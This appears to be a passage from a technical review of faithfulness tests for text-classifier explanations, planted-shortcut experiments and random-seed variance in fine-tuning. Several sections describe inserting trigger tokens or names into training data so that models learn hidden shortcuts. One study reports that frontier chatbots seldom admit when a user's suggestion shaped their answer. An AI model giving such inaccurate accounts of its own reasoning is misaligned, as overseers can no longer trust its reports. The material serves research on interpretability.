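Each method scored best when AOPC removed words the same way the method did. The padding version of AOPC removes unimportant words instead of important ones. Ju and colleagues conclude that AOPC measures how similar two explanation methods are and shouldn't be used to rank them.

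That may go too far, since methods based on deletion don't always score higher. In Zhou and Shah's tests on RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 0.525 on a version of AOPC that deletes every word in turn. Deleting one word at a time scored 0.509, Shapley values 0.612, and random scores 0.218. The gap between Shapley values and integrated gradients was much larger in Chen and colleagues' test of BERT on SNLI, where Shapley values scored 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.34. The two tests used different data and deleted different numbers of words, so it's hard to say what explains the difference.

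Deletion also produces strange inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) reports a median length of 20 words for a sample of SNLI examples, so deleting ten words typically removes half the text. The model never saw such fragments in training, so its probability may fall because the input is odd rather than because the missing words were important.

Edin and colleagues also found that AOPC scores from different models aren't comparable. On the same short Yelp reviews, the best possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. RoBERTa's lower score on IMDB therefore doesn't mean that its explanations were worse than BERT's. Rankings of explanation methods within a single model mostly stayed the same after Edin and colleagues corrected for this, and Chen and colleagues used AOPC only for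 such rankings. The problem can arise even between models that differ only in their random seed, so a good score for a model trained on 200 reviews doesn't show that the explanations of one trained on nine are good.

Other measures of faithfulness can give different rankings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are comprehensiveness, which deletes the important words as AOPC does, and sufficiency, which keeps only those words.

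Suppose again that "great" and "superb" are each enough to make a review positive, and that an explanation names only "great". Keeping only that word preserves the prediction, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency. Deleting it leaves the prediction the same, because "superb" is still there, so the explanation gets zero for comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is right in general, and that researchers should justify their choice by what they want the explanation to show.

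Chen and colleagues wanted to know which words their models depended on, so deleting words was a reasonable choice. A more direct check would be to plant a known shortcut in the training data and see whether the explanations highlight it.

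## Whether such explanations can find a known shortcut

To run a planted-shortcut test, researchers add a cue to the training data that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then see whether an explanation method ranks the cue first. The advantage over AOPC is that they know which words the model used.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked this out as a procedure for text classifiers. They used two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST2 (whose texts average only 20 words), and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in these texts, such as "#0" and "#1", and built three kinds of cue from them:

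- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" give the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant a cue, they copied random texts from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label to match the cue, regardless of its content. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the token by itself did not predict the label.

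They then trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and tested both on new texts that all contained the cue. BERT's lowest score after training on the mixed data was 99.7%, while BERT trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels, so the first model must have used the cue. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 points or less, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut.

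### How well each method finds the cue

Bastings and colleagues compared four types of explanation method. The simplest uses gradients. Each word enters the network as a vector, and the gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each number in that vector changes. The word's score is either the length of the gradient or the average of its entries. A second method, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry in the word's vector and adds up the results.

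Gradients can be close to zero even for a crucial word if the model is so confident that small changes make no difference. Integrated Gradients avoids this by moving from a baseline *b*, which stands for missing text, to the real input *x* in *m* steps:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\left(b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

Here *f* is the model's output for the label, and the sum is over the gradients for word *i* at points between the baseline and the real text. The model becomes confident somewhere between the two, and the words responsible have large gradients there.

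LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words masked, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which words are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's score is its weight in the formula.

Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking, which means first place for a single token and the first two places for the other cues. These are averages over the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence:

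| Method | Single token: BERT / LSTM | Token in context: BERT / LSTM | Ordered pair: BERT / LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.53 |
| Gradient (average) | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

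Gradient length found nearly every cue in BERT but only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token cues. Gradient times input scored perfectly on single-token cues in the LSTM but poorly on all types of cue in BERT.

Small choices in the set-up also mattered a lot. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradients instead of taking their length cut precision for single tokens from 0.99 to 0.41. The table's figures for Integrated Gradients use a placeholder token as the baseline. Using padding instead raised the method's precision for single tokens in BERT from 0.71 to 0.79 on SST2 but lowered it from 0.99 to 0.28 on IMDB.

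The test is fairly easy in some ways, because the cue tokens are unique, predict the label perfectly, and appear in about one training text in six. Bastings and colleagues also left out word overlap, because a reader could hardly spot it from a few highlighted words. They didn't test Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues used for few-shot models. They also trained each model only once, so the scores might differ with another random seed.

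### When the analyst doesn't know the cue

Bastings and colleagues recommend choosing a type of shortcut to look for, testing the methods on a planted example of it, and using the best one on the real model. This works only if the analyst suspects the right type. An analyst who tested gradient times input on the LSTM with only single-token shortcuts could see a precision of 1.00 and trust the method, although its precision for token-in-context shortcuts on IMDB was only 0.35.

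The analyst also has to recognise the cue. A token like "#0" looks out of place in a film review, but a real cue may look ordinary. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their LSTM-based model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. But its attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, gave the articles only 10.3% of the total on average over 11 runs. That is close to the articles' 7.9% share of the words, so an analyst would have had little reason to notice them.

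Explanations can also raise false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models with planted cues. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that score parts of the input sometimes pointed to a cue even when the model didn't use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) rates some methods more favorably, and proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues.

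Given these findings, stop words at the top of Chen and colleagues' lists of important words could be a real shortcut, as in the beer reviews, or a false alarm. A list without suspicious words doesn't rule out a shortcut either.

A better option may be to generate many suspected shortcuts automatically and test each one. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose patterns in the training data and write a small program for each that checks whether a text has it. It keeps the patterns statistically linked to a label. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's probability for the linked label falls.

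For MNLI, this produced ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly linked to contradiction in the data. So a model doesn't necessarily use every cue in its training data. The method can only find patterns that a program can check for, and rewriting a sentence may change more than the pattern.

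### Tracing a cue to attention heads

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted more natural cues and searched the network for the parts that process them. They took short extracts from IMDB reviews and inserted one actor's name into some positive ones and another's into some negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive.

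The model learned the shortcut from very few examples. When about 75 of the roughly 25,000 training reviews (0.3%) contained cues, inserting the misleading actor's name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. With cues in 1%, the model misclassified nearly every review that had the misleading name. At 0.1%, the results depended on the actors. Accuracy on negative reviews with the misleading name fell by about 15 points for two of the four pairs of names, and by less than one point for the other two. A planted-shortcut test therefore has to confirm that the model uses the cue.

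Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later positions. The model gives its answer at the last position. To find the heads responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on the same review with the cue name and with a random name, then moved the output of individual components from one run to the other. A few heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect on the answer. They paid more attention to the cue name than to random names and pushed the model towards the label that went with it.

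Their explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), scores each word by what these heads copy from it:

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \text{LD}\left(x_i^{l-1}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\right)$$

*H* is the set of heads whose output shifts the balance between "A" and "B" by more than a chosen threshold. For head *h* in layer *l*, the first factor is the attention from the last position *T* to word *i*. In the second factor, the matrix *W* turns the word's current vector into the information that the head would copy, and LD is the difference that this information makes between the scores for "A" and "B". For example, if a head gives a name 0.6 of its attention and the copied information raises the score for "A" by 2 points relative to "B", the name gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from that head. A comma with 0.1 of the attention and a difference of 0.2 gets 0.02.

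Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with Integrated Gradients and LIME by checking how well each method's scores separated the cue name from random names in the same reviews. HTA and LIME both did better than Integrated Gradients. They ranked cue names above random ones about equally well, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. HTA also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

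However, they designed HTA after studying how GPT-2 processes actors' names and then tested it on actors' names, so it may do less well on other cues. The comparison also looked only at the scores for names, so it doesn't show how often the cue would score highest of all the words in a review. And if a model gathers information from the whole sentence at the final full stop, HTA could give the full stop a high score even though the full stop itself means nothing.

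### Explanations from a handful of examples

Suppose a developer has several models that do equally well on MNLI and wants to know which will do best on HANS, but has only ten HANS examples. Counting each model's errors on those ten examples gives a noisy measure, because the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested whether explanations could do better. They wrote a formula for each suspected shortcut, using the words' importance scores. For the subsequence shortcut, the formula compares the scores of the shared words in the premise and the hypothesis. For PAWS, it averages the scores of the swapped words. The model that appears to use the shortcut least should do best on the new data.

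They trained several versions of RoBERTa with different numbers of challenge examples in their training data, then repeatedly drew ten examples to rank the models. The figures below show the share of model pairs that each approach ranked correctly. Guessing gives about 50%. The importance scores come from SHAP, a common way to approximate Shapley values.

| Challenge set | Accuracy on ten examples | Best formula | Other formulas |
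|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 56.6–76.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50.4–69.2% |
| HANS, constituent | 81.6% | 87.1% | 50.6–75.2% |

The best formula beat plain accuracy on all three sets, though on two of them only by a few points or less. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which formula was best, and all the others did worse than plain accuracy. Singhal and colleagues had also designed the best formulas for the specific shortcut, so using them depends on knowing what to look for. One advantage of the formulas is that they don't need labels for the ten examples.

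Explanations were less reliable for comparing different kinds of model. On PAWS, Singhal and colleagues compared RoBERTa with two other pre-trained models, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The formula based on shared words ranked two pairs correctly 99.6% of the time and two others 0% of the time. The difference it detected between the models was consistent but didn't show which was better.

Explanation quality may also depend on how much training data the model had. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) used attention weights, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values to explain BERT and RoBERTa models trained on between eight examples and a full dataset. They compared prompt-based fine-tuning with classifier-head fine-tuning on tweet sentiment and SNLI.

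Zhou, Adel and colleagues first measured plausibility, which is how well the highest-scoring words match those people marked as important. With few examples, the prompt-based models had more plausible explanations, but this advantage disappeared with more data. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, because if a model relies on a silly shortcut, a faithful explanation should look implausible. They suggest that prompt-based models learn the task faster, so the result may reflect the models more than the explanations.

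They measured faithfulness with a test similar to AOPC that tracks the model's performance instead of its probabilities. Shapley values did best, and their explanations were more faithful for classifier-head models than for prompt-based models at every training size. But the results may be less reliable with eight training examples, where performance has less room to fall.

Zhou, Adel and colleagues also explained Vicuna, a larger generative model based on LLaMA, with eight examples in its prompt. Its Shapley values were slightly more plausible than those of the best small prompt-based model, at 0.59 against 0.56 for tweets and 0.55 against 0.50 for SNLI. Its attention weights were less plausible on both tasks. Each comparison used only 100 test examples. They didn't plant a cue, so their results don't show whether Shapley values would find a shortcut in a model trained on eight examples.

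### Removing the information that the task requires

A check that takes less compute is to remove information the task requires and measure how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains. For NLI, this could be the premise. If accuracy rises almost as much without the premise as with it, the model has probably learned cues in the hypothesis. The analyst needs to know what information the task requires, but not which cue the model uses. The check adds only one test run before fine-tuning and one after.

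Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, applied it to language models that answer questions about videos. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about short clips from a dataset called Something-Something v2 (SSv2), with wrong options that differ in what happens over time, such as moving an object left instead of right. They first removed every question that the original model answered correctly three times out of three without the video. They then tested the model on SSv2 and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and differently worded questions:

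| Test | Before: with video / text only | After: with video / text only |
|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | 49.1% / 19.3% | 89.6% / 49.8% |
| Perception Test | 61.1% / 21.3% | 61.1% / 38.3% |

On SSv2, the fine-tuned model could answer half the questions without seeing the video. It also made better use of the video than it did before fine-tuning, since the gap between its scores with and without the video grew from 29.8 to 39.8 points. The score with the video, 89.6%, doesn't distinguish between these two sources of improvement. On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points while accuracy with the video stayed the same.

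The shortcut appeared quickly. Text-only accuracy on SSv2 was far above chance after one pass through the data, and after training on only 1,000 questions. All seven models that Shin and colleagues tested gained at least 20 points without the video.

The 17-point rise on Perception Test is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than the SSv2 result. Shin and colleagues removed the questions that the original model could answer from the text, which pushed its text-only score below chance. Guessing at random among the three options would score 33.3%, which is 12 points above the original model and only 5 points below the fine-tuned one. Still, the fine-tuned model usually strongly favoured one option even without the video, so it wasn't simply unsure.

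This kind of check can't find every shortcut. Removing the premise would hide a model's reliance on word overlap, because the model needs both sentences to compare their words. Shuffling the words, as Kavumba and colleagues did with HANS, is a better check in that case.

### Explanations of current models

Researchers still disagree about how to test explanations of newer models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that beat simpler ones in all 40 comparisons on two question sets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. But these comparisons changed the input and measured the effect on the output, so they have some of the same weaknesses as AOPC. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a flaw in another common pair of tests. These tests partly hide words according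 to the scores a method gives them, so methods with different average scores leave different amounts of the text visible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models and calls this an open problem.

Tests with a known answer have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored a model's internal features instead of its input words. They used pairs of texts that differed only in emotional content they had added or deleted. The methods located added content fairly well, scoring 0.792 (chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1), but scored only 0.520 for deleted content. Zhou, Booth and colleagues had similarly found that explanations for images often detected a watermark's presence better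 than its absence. A model that draws conclusions from what a text leaves out may therefore be especially hard to explain.

Current chatbots can also explain their answers in words, which raises the same question of faithfulness. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models questions that came with a suggested answer, and told the models to state what information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

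Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Averaging accuracy on the two kinds of case gives scores between 0.50 and 0.66, where chance is 0.50.

Training on the results of such repeats helped four smaller open models recognise the influence of users' suggestions. Their scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. But the training data had to cover different kinds of information. When Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its score for recognising the influence of a software tool's output fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

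## Same data, different random seed: how far fine-tuned models differ

An explanation describes one trained model, but another run on the same data may produce a model that works differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT 100 times on MNLI. Every run used the whole training set, not a few examples, and started from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples.

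All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. They were also fairly similar on most of HANS, but not on the lexical overlap pairs where the right answer is "non-entailment":

| Type of pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
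| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| All five types | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |

One model got two thirds of the swapped pairs right and another got none, although their MNLI scores differed by at most 1.2 points. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported an accuracy anywhere from 5% to 55% on the whole group of examples that includes the swapped pairs.

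Every model learned the shortcut to some extent. The best got only 55% on these pairs, while all of them got at least 93% where lexical overlap gives the right answer. Chance affected how strongly each model relied on the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, so small random differences in training determine which one a run reaches.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

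Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this in the weights of the same 100 models. Think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights. Training moves downhill, and two runs may end in the same valley or in different ones. To find out which, Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two trained models, θ_A and θ_B:

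$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one model to the other. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.6, there is a barrier of 0.2 between them.

They first compared the five models that did best on the difficult lexical overlap pairs with the five that did worst. There was little or no barrier between models within each group, but there were large barriers between the two groups. They then sorted all the models into two clusters by the barriers between them. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on these pairs fairly well, even though the barriers came from the loss on MNLI alone. Models trained on QQP also formed clusters, which predicted their accuracy on PAWS.

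Most of the models that relied on the shortcut still did so after longer training. On QQP, those near the edge of their cluster sometimes drifted towards the better cluster, while those near the centre moved further into their own.

Models in the better region still use shortcuts. Models that did well on the constituent pairs in HANS tended to be in the other cluster, which relied on lexical overlap. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the better cluster as using shortcuts that need some grammar and the other as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words. The clusters also differed in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so they may not differ only in how they handle unusual sentences.

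### Initial weights and data order

On smaller datasets, even ordinary test scores vary a lot between seeds. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, using BERT-large on three small tasks: RTE (two-way entailment, 2,500 training examples), MRPC (paraphrases, 3,700) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical, 8,600). They also used SST, which has 67,000 sentences from film reviews. Even the small tasks have far more examples than a typical few-shot sample.

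A single seed usually controls both the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds and trained a model for every combination of 25 heads and 25 orders, or 625 runs per small task. For SST they used 15 of each. They could then hold one factor fixed and see how much the scores still varied. These are the average standard deviations, in points (CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100):

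| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Same starting head, different orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same order, different starting heads | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two factors contribute about equally, but fixing either one removes little of the variance. Based on the squares of the standard deviations in the table, fixing the head removes about 10% of the variance on MRPC and 9% on RTE, and fixing the order removes about 6% on each. Most of the variation must come from the combination of head and order, or from other chance effects in the run.

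Training may be extremely sensitive to small changes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that image classifiers whose starting weights differ by a single bit can make predictions that differ as much as those of classifiers trained with different seeds, though this depends on the length of training.

Dodge and colleagues report that some seeds are significantly better than others. But they compared the best and worst of the seeds they had tried, which would differ somewhat even if all seeds were equally good. If we multiply each of their eight p-values by the number of possible pairs of seeds, a strict correction, only two stay below 0.05. Better evidence for their claim is that one initialization of the classification head ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST.

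Trying many seeds also raises the best score. The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On MRPC, the best BERT run beat the published scores of newer models such as RoBERTa. Comparing one method's best run with another's typical run can therefore be very misleading.

### Runs that fail to train

Some of these runs never learned the task. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) calls a run failed if it ends up no more accurate than always giving the most common label. The paper separates such failures from differences between runs that trained equally well.

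Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause fine-tuning runs to fail, as researchers had often claimed. They fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. But three epochs on 1,000 examples is only about 190 updates to the weights. When they trained for as many updates as on the full data, only one run failed across all three tasks. Accuracy was still lower with fewer examples, but training was about as stable.

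Another proposed explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns a new task, but the failed models hadn't learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving both labels a probability of one half. They did get worse at predicting missing words, and restoring the original weights in about ten of the 24 layers was often enough to bring that ability back.

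Instead, Mosbach and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers were almost zero, so those layers barely changed while the top layers changed a lot. Large updates at the start of training seem to cause this. BERT's original training recipe used the optimiser Adam without a step called bias correction, which multiplies the learning rate α at update *t* by a factor that is small early on:

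$$\alpha_t = \alpha\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

With the usual settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999), the factor is 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth.

Their remedy is to put bias correction back, keep the learning rate small and train for 20 epochs instead of three. These are the results over 25 seeds, with the original recipe first in each cell:

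| Task | Standard deviation | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 4.5 → 2.7 | 50.9 → 67.3 | 67.5 → 71.1 |
| MRPC | 3.9 → 0.8 | 84.0 → 90.3 | 91.2 → 91.7 |
| CoLA | 25.6 → 1.8 | 45.6 → 62.1 | 64.6 → 65.3 |

The means rose much more than the best scores, so the remedy mainly prevents bad runs. On RTE, the improvement is larger than the fall in standard deviation suggests. The original runs averaged 50.9%, below the 53% from always giving the most common label, so most of them must have failed. Failed runs all have similar scores, which kept the original standard deviation low.

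The number of epochs is a poor guide to training length when there are only a few examples. Twenty epochs on 48 examples would be only 60 updates at the batch size used here.

### The same problem in RoBERTa-large

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, repeated this kind of test on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. They describe it as a study of large language models, but the only model is RoBERTa-large, with five seeds per task. The figures they call variances are standard deviations:

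| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 363,846 | 92.0% | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 94.5% | 0.16 |
| RTE, GLUE settings | 2,490 | 84.0% | 0.47 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 90.3% | 0.93 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 68.4% | 2.83 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 79.0% | 12.21 |
| COPA | 400 | 73.2% | 12.83 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE settings | 2,500 | 69.6% | 18.22 |

RTE appears twice in the table, with standard deviations of 0.47 and 18.22. The two entries used almost the same number of examples, but the second used twice the learning rate. Three runs at about 83% and two at about 50% would give almost exactly the second result, so two of the five runs seem to have failed. Failed runs could also explain why MultiRC was so unstable despite its 27,243 examples. The differences in the table therefore probably depend more on the training settings than on the tasks themselves.

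Failures of this kind still occur in newer work. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds on several persuasion datasets. On one, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points, but one run never correctly identified a positive example.

### How much of the variation comes from the test set?

Runs can also get different scores without differing in quality. Suppose every run gets 320 of 400 test examples right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 80 right. Every run has an expected accuracy of 90%, but their scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points because the number of lucky guesses varies. On a much larger test set, the luck would mostly average out.

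Jordan worked out how large this effect should be for tasks with two labels:

$$\text{Var}(\text{test error}) \approx \frac{\text{average error}}{2n} + \text{Var}(\text{true error})$$

Here *n* is the number of test examples, and the true error is the error rate on unlimited data of the same kind. The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that when 30% of them give an example a particular label, that label is right about 30% of the time.

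Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC and used a related method to estimate how much their true accuracy varied. For BERT-base, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.80 points on the test set but only 0.21 in true accuracy. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so choosing seeds by validation score gained almost nothing. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation in test scores came from real differences between the models.

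The same formula suggests that, after Mosbach and colleagues' remedy, the runs differed less than the measured variation implies. The average error on RTE was 32.7% on 278 test examples, so the test set alone should produce a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. They measured 2.7. If the formula holds here, the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy was only about 1.2 points.

Chance in the test set could explain how much the 100 BERT models differed on MNLI, but not on HANS. For three labels, Jordan's formula gives a minimum standard deviation of about 0.23 points on the 9,815 MNLI test pairs. A hundred equally good models would then typically span about 1.2 points, which is the range McCoy and colleagues found. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each type, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but on the swapped pairs it was 17.

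Jordan found something similar in image classifiers, whose true accuracy varied across seeds by 0.034 points on photographs like those in the training data and by 0.257 points on sketches. Seeds seem to matter most when the test data differ from the training data, which is also when shortcuts do the most harm.

### Same accuracy, different answers

The spread of accuracy can also hide differences between models. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give the example of two models that have the same accuracy but disagree on every test example, because each gets the opposite half of the test set right.

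A simple way to detect this is pairwise disagreement, the average share of test examples to which two runs give different labels:

$$D = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^k \neq \hat{y}_j^k\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of runs, *n* is the number of test examples, and the term in brackets is 1 if runs *i* and *j* give example *k* different labels and 0 otherwise. Du and Nguyen also tested a version that corrects for chance agreement, one that compares the models' probabilities instead of their labels, and three that compare the models' internal vectors. They dropped one of the last three, SVCCA, because it didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones in the lower layers.

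They then used the measures to judge methods that are meant to make fine-tuning more stable. These are the results for BERT-large on MRPC, with ten seeds per method:

| Method | Standard deviation of F1 | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.2 | 9.1% |
| Mixout (randomly substitutes pre-trained weights during training) | 0.7 | 8.8% |
| Pull weights towards their pre-trained values | 1.2 | 8.7% |
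| Lower learning rates in lower layers | 1.3 | 8.2% |
| Restart the top five layers from random weights | 0.8 | 7.1% |

Mixout looks the most stable by standard deviation but the second least stable by disagreement. Du and Nguyen take this to mean that the measures capture different things. That's probably true, but a standard deviation from ten runs is quite uncertain, so two equally stable methods could easily produce values of 0.7 and 1.2. Restarting the top layers was the only method that beat standard fine-tuning on every measure and dataset.

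Pairs of the 100 BERT models had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI examples. They still shared most of their mistakes, since two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on at least 27% of examples.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often two runs are both right. They report 52.3% for MRPC and use it to argue that runs with similar accuracy can make very different predictions. This figure must be wrong, because if each run is right about 90% of the time, both must be right at least 80% of the time. The paper's own figures for accuracy and agreement imply about 86%.

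### When the choice of examples varies too

Someone who can label only a few examples also has to choose which ones, and that choice adds another source of chance. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) compared four sources for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base: the choice of 1,000 labelled examples, the split into training and test data, the order of the examples, and the starting weights.

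To study the order, for instance, they fixed the other three factors, trained with ten different orders, and calculated the standard deviation of the scores. They repeated this for 100 settings of the other factors and averaged the results to get *c*. They also took the mean score for each of the 100 settings, and the standard deviation of these means, *m*, reflects the other factors. Finally, they let everything vary at once to get the total standard deviation *g*. The importance of a factor is

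$$\text{importance} = \frac{c-m}{g}$$

If *c* is 3 points, *m* is 1 and *g* is 3.2, the importance is about 0.6. A score above zero is meant to show that the factor matters more than all the others combined.

| Source of chance | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Split into training and test data | 0.52 |
| Choice of labelled examples | 0.34 |
| Order, tasks with two labels | 0.25 |
| Order, tasks with more labels | −0.14 |
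| Starting weights, tasks with two labels | 0.19 |
| Starting weights, more labels | −0.30 (BERT), 0.04 (RoBERTa) |

Repeating the measurement for many settings matters because a single setting can mislead. In a test of in-context learning with the model Flan-T5, example order seemed to cause a standard deviation of 3.0 points when the researchers fixed the other factors just once, more than the 2.2 points they got by varying all the factors. When they averaged over many settings of the other factors, the standard deviation from example order was 0.9 points.

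But the scores are hard to interpret. For BERT on the film-review task SST2, importance was 0.45 for order and 0.33 for starting weights. If the factors acted separately, at most one could outweigh all the others and score above zero. Both can do so only because *c* includes effects that depend on the combination of factors, and these count toward each factor's score. So Pecher and colleagues' method averages over interactions but doesn't remove them. The result fits Dodge and colleagues' data, where most of the variation remained after fixing either seed.

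The score for the data split also reflects chance differences between test sets, because each new split has new test examples. For few-shot work, the choice of labelled examples is probably the most relevant factor, and running several seeds on one fixed sample would not show its effect.

### The seed used in pre-training

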